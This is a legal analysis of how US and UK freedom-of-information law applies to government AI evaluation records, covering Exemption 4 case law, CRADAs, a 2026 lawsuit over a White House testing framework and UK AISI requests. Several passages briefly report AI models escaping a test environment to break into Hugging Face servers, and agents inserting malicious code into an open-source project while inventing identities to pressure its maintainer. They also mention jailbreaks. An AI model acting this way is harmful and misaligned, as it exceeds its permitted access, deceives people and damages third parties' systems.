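Exemption 4 covers only information obtained from a person, which includes a company but not a federal agency. In the Boeing case, four of the documents contained the FAA's own comments. Tatel accepted that the FAA had not obtained these comments from Boeing, but held that it could withhold them where they would reveal what Boeing had supplied. FlyersRights wanted to limit this rule to documents that repeat or summarise a company's information, not those that analyse it. Tatel rejected that limit because the statute contains no such distinction. He added that an agency can sometimes release its analysis without exposing the underlying data, and must explain why when it cannot. The FAA released two of the four documents with redactions and withheld the other two entirely.

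A developer who lends CAISI a model supplies access to it, but CAISI itself measures that the model solves, say, 57 per cent of a set of hacking problems. In 1969 a federal judge in New York held that the exemption for confidential business information did not apply to test data an agency had generated itself. Consumers Union, which publishes product ratings, had asked the Veterans Administration for the results of its tests on hearing aids that manufacturers wanted to sell to it. In 2010 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the Federal Reserve had not "obtained" the details of its own emergency loans from the banks that borrowed, even though a reader might infer from a loan that a bank was in trouble.

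A developer would answer that a score can still reveal its secrets, such as an unannounced model's ability to write working attacks. Under the reasoning of the Federal Reserve case, however, that is only an inference from the government's work. The developer would have a better argument if CAISI had used unpublished instructions from the company's engineers to get the score and described them in the report. CAISI could then redact the instructions and release the score.

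Transcripts are harder to classify because CAISI writes the prompts but the answers come from the developer's model, often running on the developer's computers. Some developers hide a model's full reasoning from ordinary customers, partly so that competitors cannot train on it, and a government log might contain that reasoning. No court seems to have decided whether a model's output is information obtained from the company that runs it.

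### How much harm an agency must show

Under the foreseeable harm rule, the agency must also show that release would damage an interest that Exemption 4 protects. *Seife v. FDA* (Chin, 2022) was the first appeals court decision on what that interest is. Charles Seife, a science writer, wanted the trial reports for Exondys 51, a drug for a fatal muscle disease in boys. Its maker, Sarepta, had tested it on twelve patients in the two studies at issue. Reviewers across five FDA offices unanimously recommended rejecting the drug, but a senior official, Janet Woodcock, overruled them, and the head of the FDA backed her. Seife received about 45,000 pages, with parts of the trial reports redacted.

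The government and Sarepta argued that the exemption protects confidentiality itself. Judge Denny Chin rejected this because releasing a secret always destroys its secrecy, so the requirement to show harm would mean nothing. He held that the agency must show harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, but he set a low standard for doing so, declining Seife's request to require a measurable loss in the information's value. Sarepta's chief of staff explained how competitors could use the data to save time on similar drugs, and Seife's own expert conceded that it had a "small incremental value to competitors". Chin found this evidence sufficient. He called the dispute inside the FDA concerning, but wrote that FOIA has no exception for cases where disclosure would serve public health.

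AI developers compete at least as fiercely as drug companies, and a sworn statement explaining how rivals could use a detailed account of a model's safeguards would probably justify withholding that account. A score alone on a public test is much less useful to rivals, especially once anyone can buy access to the model and run the test. The developer may mainly be worried about bad publicity. Under the old legal test, the D.C. Circuit did not count losses from embarrassing revelations as competitive harm, but courts have not settled whether such losses now count as harm to commercial interests.

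Chin's ruling binds judges only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. A federal judge in San Francisco decided in 2019 that the exemption protects confidentiality itself. Other judges there need not follow that decision, but a requester who sues in California because its law is more favorable on other points risks a similar ruling on this one.

### Cooperative research agreements

Congress has given agencies a much stronger protection for joint research. Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a federal laboratory and an outside partner pool staff, equipment or other resources for a research project, but the government cannot pay the partner. 15 U.S.C. § 3710a(c)(7) forbids the laboratory to disclose the partner's confidential information. It also lets the laboratory protect results that the government helped produce, if they would be confidential had the partner supplied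 them. This protection can last up to five years from when the results are produced.

The CRADA provision would close the gap in Exemption 4. It would let NIST treat CAISI's own scores as if the developer had handed them over, for up to five years, which is far longer than a model stays current. The Justice Department lists the provision among the statutes that courts have accepted under Exemption 3, in cases involving the National Institutes of Health and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The foreseeable harm rule does not apply to material under Exemption 3, so NIST would not have to show that release would cause harm. But the protection is optional for results the government produces, so NIST could sign a CRADA and still publish them.

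The known testing agreements do not appear to be CRADAs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (August 2024) calls those with OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda of understanding. In May 2026 a spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, Axios, 2026). NIST described the deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI only as "agreements". NIST does use the term CRADA when it applies, as in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (March 2026), which announced an agreement with a non-profit that builds software for testing models and data without exposing them.

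This evidence isn't conclusive. A judge would look at an agreement's terms and the authority NIST used to make it, as well as its title, and nobody has published the texts. Several of these companies also joined the consortium NIST set up around its AI safety institute, whose members did sign a CRADA, but NIST would have to show that a particular test took place under that agreement. For future tests, the Commerce Department could sign CRADAs with the developers without new legislation.

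### A company's right to stop a release

An agency may not be free to release a developer's information even if it wants to. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information they learn at work, unless a law or valid regulation authorises it. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and loss of the job. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit held that the Act covers at least everything that Exemption 4 protects. Officials may publish an internal memo that Exemption 5 covers, but to publish a developer's confidential material they need the developer's consent or some legal authority.

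The Trade Secrets Act could also weaken the foreseeable harm rule, because the rule lets an agency withhold exempt material without showing harm if another law forbids release. If the Act counts as such a law, an agency would never have to show harm under Exemption 4. The trial judge in Seife's case ruled partly on this basis, as Crowell's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of Competitive Harm* notes, but Chin left the question open. He did point out that Congress had excluded Exemption 3 from the harm rule but not Exemption 4, which is a good reason to think Congress meant the rule to have some effect on Exemption 4.

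Companies cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act, but they can challenge a planned release under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on suing agencies. The Supreme Court held this in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), where the carmaker wanted to stop the government from releasing reports on its hiring of women and minorities. Since 1987, an executive order has required agencies to warn companies and hear their objections before releasing information that may be confidential. Sarepta and the FDA discussed the redactions for weeks, and Sarepta then joined the lawsuit as a defendant.

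A developer that sues to block release has a harder task than a requester who sues to obtain it, because the judge asks only whether the agency decided reasonably on the evidence before it, rather than deciding the matter afresh. But a developer may be able to appeal an order to release records even when the government does not. The Agriculture Department did not appeal the order to release the food stamp figures, but a grocers' trade association did, and the Supreme Court held that it had standing because release would probably cost its members money.

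### One file, record by record

Suppose a newspaper asks NIST for its file on an American model that NIST tested under an ordinary memorandum and that has been on sale for six months.

NIST should release most of the testing agreement. It has announced that such agreements exist, and a term that both sides negotiated is hard to describe as information obtained from one of them, although judges have sometimes accepted that description for prices. The developer could fairly ask NIST to redact a technical annex that explains how officials connect to its systems. The clauses on publication and ownership of the results have little competitive value, and the newspaper would learn from them what CAISI had promised.

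The developer's own material will mostly stay secret. Descriptions of safeguards, instructions for an unreleased version and the company's internal test results closely resemble the Boeing engineering data that the 737 MAX ruling allowed the government to withhold, so the same reasoning applies to them.

The newspaper has its strongest claim to the scores, because CAISI produced them. Confidentiality alone is a weak reason to withhold them, though other exemptions may apply to scores from hacking or weapons tests. NIST would have to release the final report's methods, scores and conclusions, but could remove passages that describe how the developer built its defences. To withhold the whole report, it would have to show, as the FAA did for two documents, that nothing meaningful would remain after the redactions.

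Once a developer has published information, an agency can no longer withhold it as confidential. For example, NIST could not now withhold as company secrets the weaknesses and fixes that OpenAI and Anthropic described in their 2025 posts about CAISI's tests. It could still withhold the prompts that got past the safeguards if the company had supplied them and the posts left them out.

The requester has to show that the published information matches what the agency withheld. Seife argued that data "substantially similar" to the redacted passages was already public, but he did not identify any that had appeared by the time of his request, and he lost that argument. The newspaper should therefore list what the developer has published, with dates, and ask again if the company publishes more. A developer's published score does not determine whether CAISI can withhold a different score it obtained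 on the same test. But the company can't claim that CAISI's score is a secret the company supplied, and the newspaper may most want to see the difference between the two scores.

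## The 2026 lawsuit over the White House testing framework

In September 2026 a lawsuit forced the government to apply FOIA's exemptions to actual records of its AI testing scheme. The plaintiff, Protect Democracy, is a non-profit that says it works to stop American democracy from becoming more authoritarian. It has requested the rules of testing but no evaluation results. Its *Complaint* (2026) says that the group does not seek classified information and that its requests exclude the government's classified benchmarks and thresholds. Anyone who wanted an American model's scores would have to file a separate request.

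### From four requests to a lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy sent the same request to four bodies: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and the Treasury. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asks for the text of the voluntary framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority behind it, along with the equivalent records about Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws. The group also asked all four to expedite the request, which obliged them to decide within ten days whether to do so.

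ONCD replied on the tenth day that it would need "more than 20 days due to limited resources" (El-Mallawany 2026, *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*). The science office said it could not accept requests sent as attachments, so Protect Democracy pasted its letter into an email and sent it again on 25 August. The Treasury and the export-control bureau had not acknowledged the requests by 1 September, when the group sued.

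Protect Democracy asked at the same time for a preliminary injunction, a court order made before the whole case is decided. Its *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) proposed that the agencies finish searching by 15 September and hand over the records, with a Vaughn index of anything withheld, by 30 September. The 2015 cyber information-sharing law, which officials had said Gold Eagle depended on, was due to expire that day. The *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) cites earlier cases in which judges in Washington set similar deadlines, including for records about the 2020 census while the count was still going on.

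Under a deal set out in a joint report to the court on 15 September, the group narrowed its requests to the framework's text, the Gold Eagle terms given to AI companies, documents naming the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. It dropped its requests for lists of the companies taking part.

### What the witnesses said they could not do

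Six people gave sworn declarations in support of the motion, including Josh Becker, a California state senator whose district includes part of Silicon Valley. *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Becker, 2026) describes a state bill, SB 813, that would set up a commission to designate private organisations to check AI systems against safety standards. Developers could choose whether to take part. The standards might cover cybersecurity and models acting on their own, as the federal framework reportedly does. Becker says legislators cannot decide whether to follow the federal rules or depart from them because "the Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". He adds that they have to legislate knowing that federal officials may claim state AI laws are invalid, and that he cannot tell constituents whether a shutdown like the one in June could happen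 again.

Becker's deadline had probably passed before the case began. California's constitution bars the legislature from passing most bills after 31 August in an even-numbered year, and Protect Democracy filed its motion on 1 September. But Becker also wanted the records for implementing new laws, which comes later.

Justin Hendrix edits Tech Policy Press, a non-profit news site. Hendrix (2026), in *Declaration of Justin Hendrix in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, says that reporters cannot check officials' statements against the framework's text or find out whether access to it has favoured government insiders, though he does not claim that it has. He adds that his site has covered classified programmes before, but never an unclassified system of rules that was available to a handful of private companies but not to the public.

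The other outside witnesses were in business. Arthur Rothrock's company, which makes software for litigators, lost access to two Anthropic models in June and had already sued the government over the loss. He says he cannot find out whether his competitors are among the roughly 100 organisations that officials approved for early access. Tom Chavez, who founds and funds start-ups, and Griff Bohm, who invests in companies that check AI systems, say they are investing without knowing the rules. Bohm supports government review before release, and Protect Democracy uses his declaration to argue that publication would not harm the programme.

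This evidence mainly helps show urgency. FOIA has no general public interest test, so a judge deciding whether an exemption applies cannot order a document released just because a legislator or an investor needs it.

### Thirty records, all withheld

On 30 October, ONCD told the group that it would release nothing, despite the September agreement, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes. The letter covers all four defendants and comes with a Vaughn index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes in detail. The government found 30 records totalling 60 pages and said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

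| Records | Dates (2026) | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (another statute), 5 (internal advice) |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners officials had cleared | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (business information) |

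The index alone revealed that officials were clearing partners five weeks before the framework was finished and were still doing so nearly seven weeks afterwards. It also showed that the government's only record of the legal authority for either programme is a draft order. The index lists no terms of participation for Gold Eagle, although Protect Democracy quotes a White House announcement from July that the clearinghouse had "already begun" to take in software flaws from industry. Perhaps nobody wrote the terms down, but the group could reasonably ask the judge whether the agencies searched properly.

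ONCD also handled the request as an agency subject to FOIA would, and in March it had proposed its own FOIA regulations. These steps would make it awkward for the government to argue later that FOIA does not cover the office, but the National Security Council's case shows that the government could still do so.

By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of the exemptions.

### Unclassified in August, classified in October

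On 3 August, Axios quoted an unnamed White House official as saying that the administration would not "broadcast" things to everyone "just because" they were unclassified. Protect Democracy took this as an admission that the framework was unclassified. Trump's June order also suggests this, because it calls for a classified benchmarking process but does not describe the framework as classified. Yet the October letter claims that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security".

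The government has reasonable counterarguments. An anonymous remark to a reporter does not bind it, because the D.C. Circuit accepts that officials have given up a secret only if they disclosed the same information officially and on the record. Officials can also classify a document after someone requests it. And the framework might explain how the classified threshold works or how the government protects a model during review, which would interest foreign intelligence services.

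So the change of status does not defeat the claim by itself, but the government will have to say who classified the framework, when and at what level. The letter's wording leaves the level unclear, because the classification order uses "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Withholding all seven pages is the weakest part of the claim. Press accounts summarised by Protect Democracy describe a 30-day review during which the model sits in a secure environment and officials log access to it. It is hard to see how confirming the length of a review would gravely damage the country. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which calls for release, concedes that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, and a judge could read the whole file in private in an afternoon.

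Exemption 1 is harder to apply to the 28 messages, because officials sent them to companies. Classified information may go only to people with clearance, over secure systems, so the judge will want to know how the government sent them. The government's best argument is that a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model would give a hostile state targets to break into. That is a serious reason to protect the organisations' names, but it does not justify withholding the dates or the names of the agencies that sent the messages.

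### Can a document be internal if companies have read it?

The White House invited several technology companies to discuss the framework on 4 August. Officials normally lose a privilege over a document they voluntarily show to outsiders. The companies were also looking after their own interests, much like the tribes whose papers the Supreme Court refused to treat as internal in 2001.

The government could reply that the companies saw a different version. The withheld document is dated 31 July, four days before the meeting, and Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the companies came to review "the current draft". If the versions did differ, the internal one may have kept its protection, but the one the companies saw would not have. The index does not list a second version.

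The letter also claims the stronger presidential communications privilege, which the D.C. Circuit extended to the president's close advisers in 1997. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that filed its own request for the framework, therefore oversimplified when he told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that ONCD and the other agencies "do not have executive privilege". But the 1997 ruling also held that the White House had given up the privilege for particular documents it had shown to outsiders, so the government would need to show that it had not shared the 31 July text with outsiders.

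Exemption 5 almost certainly protects the draft executive order. Officials wrote it nine days before Trump signed the final version. According to the index, it includes ONCD's discussion of legal authority with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch on the law. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit let the department withhold one of that unit's finished opinions, so a draft should be easier to withhold. Protect Democracy may learn only that the government cited no finished document explaining its authority.

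### Is the framework working law?

Exemption 5 does not protect working law, the rules an agency applies. An administration official said the framework was complete by 1 August. The index uses the word "draft" for the executive order but not in the framework's title.

The government's best reply is that the framework is voluntary and unfinished. Officials have defended its secrecy partly by citing its "evolving nature", The Daily Signal reported. But an agency can apply a policy that it may later revise. Although developers choose whether to take part, the framework may still contain instructions to officials on what to do with a model once they have it, and working law concerns those instructions.

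The messages to developers are the best evidence of whether officials were using the framework. If those from August and September refer to its procedures or criteria, the government will struggle to call it a proposal, and I expect Protect Democracy to win this point. The June and July messages help the government a little because they show that officials could clear partners without the framework. Even if Protect Democracy defeats the Exemption 5 claim, the judge would still have to consider classification and the cyber law.

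### The cyber information-sharing law

The government's Exemption 3 claim, which rests on the 2015 law, seems to be its weakest argument for withholding the framework. The law protects threat information and defensive measures that others share with the government, but the government wrote the framework itself and showed it to companies.

The government could point out that the law defines a defensive measure broadly enough to include a procedure for protecting a computer system. If a developer suggested how to store its model safely during the review, and officials copied the suggestion into the framework, that passage might qualify. The government could also argue that the customer lists in the messages were sent as part of a joint effort against hackers, but a customer's name does not describe a security weakness or a way to fix one.

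The government still has a good reason to make the argument, because the foreseeable harm rule does not apply to Exemption 3. The judge may be the first to rule on whether the 2015 law qualifies under that exemption.

### The names of the trusted partners

The government has a better case for withholding the names under Exemption 4. It says officials derived the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to ONCD. Businesses usually keep their customer lists private, and a rival could use one to poach clients. The reasoning that protected the aviation regulator's own comments in the Boeing case could also protect a government message that repeats the names of a developer's customers.

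Protect Democracy can answer that officials decided which organisations could use a model before everyone else, rather than just copying a list, and that the public has no other way to check those choices for favouritism. The government could also release the names of partners that have announced their own access, since those names are no longer secret.

Exemptions 1 and 4 are awkward to claim together here because Exemption 1 depends on the information being the government's own, while Exemption 4 depends on it coming from someone else. Agencies may claim both, and the government could say that the original lists belong to the companies while the selection is its own. But the more it stresses that selection to justify classification, the less the messages look like company information.

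### What the outcome would mean for evaluation results

If Protect Democracy obtains the framework's text, people who want evaluation results will know better what to request. The text may show which agency keeps the scores, whether developers are promised secrecy, and whether the results go to the president's advisers, all of which affect which exemption the government can claim. If the court rules that a document loses its protection as internal advice once it is shown to developers, that would also help someone requesting a draft report that CAISI had sent to the company whose model it tested.

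A win for the group would not establish a right to the scores. The group expressly excluded the classified benchmarks from its requests, and officials can defend keeping scores on those benchmarks secret much more easily than keeping a procedure secret. Neither the NSA nor NIST is a defendant, so the case will not test the NSA's own secrecy statute or NIST's agreements with developers.

The effect of a loss would depend on the reason for it. If the judge accepted that a seven-page description of the review process is properly classified, requesters would have little hope of getting scores from the same process. A ruling that the 2015 law covers the framework could be worse, because the government could then try the same argument on test results without showing any harm. Developers could also use the "derived from" argument to oppose release of scores, by saying that the scores derive from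 the models they supplied. A loss on the draft order alone would change very little.

If the plaintiffs lost, the government would cite the ruling in later cases, though one trial judge's decision does not bind other judges and the plaintiffs could appeal.

The complaint gives one example of how much evaluators can publish. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent evaluators, published an analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts of the models' actions. A requester could cite these publications to challenge a claim that publicly describing the results of a dangerous test always helps attackers.

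Protect Democracy received its answer 58 working days after its request, a small fraction of the NSA's average for complex requests. It had asked for a few specific documents, sued within four weeks and then narrowed its demands further. The answer still came a month after the date it had asked the judge to set, and it received no pages. A request for the transcripts of one evaluation would probably cover thousands of pages.

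## Requests to the UK AI Security Institute

A requester in Britain has two advantages over Protect Democracy. Officials must weigh the public interest before they rely on most exemptions, and a regulator, the Information Commissioner, can order a department to release a document without anyone going to court.

A request to UK AISI would go to the Cabinet Office. UK AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, divided DSIT's work among other departments, as the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* explains. The UK Freedom of Information Act applies to the public bodies it lists, including every government department, so UK AISI does not need its own entry as part of the Cabinet Office.

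Parliament left the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) off the list of bodies covered by the Freedom of Information Act after ministers argued that requests would distract a small agency. ARIA was set up through a 2022 Act to fund high-risk research, which now includes work on AI safety. UK AISI could also end up off the list. *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung, 2024), written by the institute's director and its chief technology officer, welcomed the government's plan to put the institute on a statutory footing. If Parliament did that by creating a separate body, the new body would have to be added to the list.

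Anyone in the world can make a request. The department has 20 working days to answer, or longer if it needs to weigh the public interest, and it can refuse if finding and extracting the information would take more than 24 hours of staff time. A disappointed requester asks the department to review its answer and then complains to the Commissioner, free of charge. Either side can appeal from the Commissioner to the First-tier Tribunal. Departments miss deadlines in Britain too. In February 2026 the Commissioner gave DSIT 30 days to answer one overdue request, according to the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). (The ICO is the Commissioner's office.)

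### What the department could withhold

Some exemptions are absolute, so the department can withhold whatever falls within them. The others are qualified and subject to the public interest test. If the cases for secrecy and disclosure are equally strong, the department must disclose the information.

| Section | What it protects | Public interest test? | Most exposed part of an evaluation file |
|---|---|---|---|
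| 22A | Continuing research that someone will publish | Yes | Transcripts and scores from unfinished work |
| 23 | Information from or about the intelligence agencies | No | Anything they supplied |
| 24 | National security | Yes | Attack methods and test questions |
| 27 | Foreign relations, and other states' confidences | Yes | Joint tests with CAISI |
| 35 | The making of government policy | Yes | Advice to ministers |
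| 36 | Candid advice and the conduct of public affairs | Yes | Drafts and emails |
| 41 | Information that an outsider supplied in confidence | Only within the law of confidence | The developer's material |
| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Yes | The developer's material, perhaps scores |

Section 23 is the hardest exemption to overcome, because the department does not have to show harm. UK AISI is not on the section's list of agencies, but it works closely with GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, which is. GCHQ's director sat on AISI's advisory board in 2024, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), and GCHQ's former AI chief became AISI's interim director in 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. A hacking test that GCHQ helped to design might well count as information about GCHQ, but a report does not count just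 because AISI's director used to work there.

Section 24 applies only where secrecy is required to safeguard national security, and it can apply to part of a document. When someone asked DSIT for information about the 2024 general election, the department at first refused under section 24. During the Commissioner's investigation it released a redacted report, and he accepted the redactions (ICO, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2025).

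UK AISI could try to invoke section 22A by describing all its testing as one continuing research programme, but it would still have to show that early release would probably harm the research or the people involved. Section 22, which covers information due for publication, requires more than a vague plan to publish. The ICO (2025) ordered the Department for Work and Pensions to release a list of AI tools that it had withheld because it meant to put them on a public register.

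Sections 35 and 36 protect much of what the American deliberative privilege protects, but two rules in section 35 make test scores easier to obtain. Once ministers have taken a policy decision, the department can no longer treat the statistics that informed it as policy-making material. Officials must also give particular weight to the public interest in releasing facts that inform a decision. Section 36 covers information that section 35 does not, and usually requires a minister to form a reasonable opinion that release would do harm.

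Section 41 protects only information that the department obtained from someone else, and only if the supplier could sue over its release. In 2006 a tribunal ordered Derry City Council to disclose the terms of its airport deal with Ryanair, partly because a contract that two sides negotiate is not information that one obtains from the other. UK AISI's testing agreements appear to be negotiated in the same way, so section 41 may not cover their terms. The exemption is nominally absolute, but a supplier cannot win a breach-of-confidence case if the public interest justified the disclosure. The public interest is therefore still weighed, though the requester starts at a disadvantage.

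Another absolute exemption, section 44, covers information that a different law forbids officials to disclose. No such law is specific to UK AISI at present, but one exists for the Home Office's animal-testing licences. A 1986 act restricts what officials can reveal about them, and in August 2026 the Upper Tribunal kept licence information from a campaign group (*Cruelty Free International v Information Commissioner* (2026)). If Parliament gave UK AISI a statute with a similar clause, requesters could lose more than they would gain from the statute's other provisions.

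### How the two sides argue the public interest

General arguments about transparency carry some weight, but successful arguments address a particular document at a particular time. Officials need to explain how releasing it would cause a specific harm, and requesters need to show what the public would learn from it that is not available elsewhere.

Thomas Elsbury asked the tax authority, HMRC, whether it used large language models to check claims for research tax relief. HMRC first confirmed that it held relevant information but refused to release it. It later changed its position and would neither confirm nor deny holding any, which the Information Commissioner accepted. In *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal allowed Elsbury's appeal. It compared HMRC's change of position to forcing a genie back into its bottle, according to SCL's *First Tier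 Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools*. HMRC had warned of fraud but had no evidence that confirming or denying would cause any. The tribunal said it would also have ruled for Elsbury on the public interest, and it saw "considerable force" in his argument that government should account for its use of AI in tax decisions.

The ruling does not bind other panels, but it fits UK AISI's practice rather well. In January 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked which companies had let the institute test their models. He refused to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). But that October he told reporters that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Once a minister has named a model, a department would struggle to refuse to say whether it holds a report on it.

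Solicitors Journal's *Williams v FCDO* reports that in 2026 a tribunal ordered the Foreign Office to release parts of a briefing pack for David Cameron's 2013 visit to China. The department had made the common argument that publicity makes officials less frank, but its claims lacked specifics.

In 2025, a majority of the Supreme Court held that officials relying on more than one qualified exemption may add together the public interest behind each before comparing the total with the case for release. The case arose from journalist Brendan Montague's request for papers about post-Brexit trade talks. A request to UK AISI would nearly always fall under several exemptions, so modest concerns about American goodwill, a developer's sales and security could together defeat a request that none of them would defeat alone.

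### What people have asked for

There appears to be no published reply to a request for UK AISI's evaluation results, and no known decision by the Commissioner or a tribunal on such a request. The known requests to the institute concern less sensitive matters. In September 2024 someone asked how it chose the guests for an invitation-only conference in San Francisco and what the event would cost. DSIT partly answered within a week (DSIT's *Response* (2024)), and it released more information when the requester complained that the explanation of the guest list was incomplete.

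In the closest decision, a requester had asked the Home Office for its evaluation of a pilot of AI tools for processing asylum applications. In June 2026 the Commissioner let the Home Office withhold the evaluation as policy-making material and as information supplied in confidence (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The precedent is discouraging but imperfect, because the Home Office was deciding whether and how to use the tools itself, whereas UK AISI mostly tests products that other people will use, often with no particular policy decision pending.

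The Commissioner has also accepted commercial arguments from DSIT, UK AISI's former department. In December 2025 he let it withhold parts of its records of ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment (ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025)). Transcripts would also raise a problem of volume. DSIT refused a request for four ministers' chatbot prompts and the answers because of the work involved (DSIT's *Response* (2025)).

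### Kennedy and the human right of access

The leading British case, *Kennedy v. Charity Commission* (2014), makes it very difficult for a requester to overcome an absolute exemption by relying on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

Dominic Kennedy, a journalist at The Times, was investigating the Mariam Appeal, a fund that the politician George Galloway had launched in connection with sanctions on Iraq. The Charity Commission had inquired into the fund and published only brief conclusions. Kennedy asked for the underlying papers, but an absolute exemption covered documents held for an inquiry. He argued that the exemption should lapse when an inquiry ends, and that Article 10 required judges to read it that way.

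The Supreme Court ruled against Kennedy by five votes to two. The majority found that Article 10 gave no general right to obtain information from the state. They also thought he did not need one, because he could seek the papers without using the UK Freedom of Information Act. He could ask the Charity Commission to disclose them under its own statutory duties of openness and the common law, then challenge a refusal in court. The two dissenters thought Article 10 did protect his request.

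Two years later, the European Court of Human Rights recognised a limited right of access for watchdogs in the Hungarian case about public defenders. British tribunals cannot adopt that reading because they must follow the Supreme Court even when a later Strasbourg judgment conflicts with it. The Upper Tribunal did so in *Moss v Information Commissioner* in 2020. Only the Supreme Court or Parliament can change the position.

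The common-law route that the judges described in *Kennedy* would be of little help against UK AISI, because it relied on the Charity Commission's statutory functions and UK AISI has no governing statute. A requester could ask a court to review a refusal to publish, but could not cite a specific duty. A newspaper refused a report under section 23 would therefore probably have to lose in every British court before it could take the Article 10 argument to the European Court of Human Rights.

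### What the institute publishes unasked

UK AISI's first published results, in May 2024, covered five models under colour names such as Red and Purple (Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024)), so readers could not tell whose they were or which ones to avoid using. The institute recorded whether a model complied with harmful requests, whether its answers were correct and whether it finished tasks such as coding challenges (AISI (2024)). It found that even basic jailbreaks worked on the models.

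At the end of 2024, the institute and its American counterpart published joint reports on two named models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The institute had evaluated 16 models by then, and Ilott and Leung explained that it could not release everything because results "often contain sensitive material". By October 2025 it had evaluated more than 30, according to Narayan (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence*.

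The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of late 2025 drew on two years of those tests. Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to about 50 per cent in 2025. The time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours on a later generation of models. DSIT's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that protection "still varies across companies" without naming the weaker ones. These figures help legislators see how fast the field is moving, but they are much less useful to someone who wants to check a particular company.

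In 2026 the institute's publications became much more specific. It published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, according to a New York Times story that The Indian Express carried as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. It then reported on GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulated attacks (AISI). In August it disclosed that, during its own testing, agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it (Dunton (2026), *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*).

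The prime minister can choose to make advice to him public. On 30 November, Burnham quoted a letter in which UK AISI warned him that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, and his office announced that he had asked the institute to publish it (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Officials would ordinarily have had a reasonable case for withholding such a letter under sections 35 and 36 of the Freedom of Information Act.

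The public still does not have a full list of the models tested, the testing agreements, or most of the transcripts, and does not know how much say developers have over publication. Developers probably have some, because the institute tests unreleased models through voluntary collaboration and ministers cite commercial sensitivity as a reason for silence. Parliamentary scrutiny is not a reliable substitute for public access. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained in September that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

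Officials can argue that Britain would lose access to models if it published findings that developers disliked, but the public evidence links its recent loss of access to Washington, not to what UK AISI published. In September Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before release, weeks after the August disclosure. But Anthropic had kept that model from every organisation outside the United States, and the White House reportedly asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back their next releases until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic had also lent the institute Mythos 5 in the summer, after the April report on Mythos. Developers may still have private objections that nobody has disclosed.

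### One report, exemption by exemption

If a journalist asked the Cabinet Office for UK AISI's final report on GPT-6 Astra, the department could hardly refuse to say whether it holds results, because the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, has told Byrne that it tested the model before OpenAI released it. The department would not have to send anything already on the institute's website. A request for one report should fall well within the cost limit.

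A section 22A claim would probably fail if the testing is over, though it might protect data that the institute is still analysing for a later Trends Report. Section 23 would exempt whatever GCHQ contributed, with no public interest test.

Under section 24, the Commissioner would very likely let the department withhold prompts that defeat safeguards, working attack code and test questions still in use. The overall scores would be harder to withhold because UK AISI has published comparable findings on GPT-5.5 and Mythos, and the department would need to explain why releasing Astra's would be more dangerous. It might be able to do so if Astra can do something that earlier models could not.

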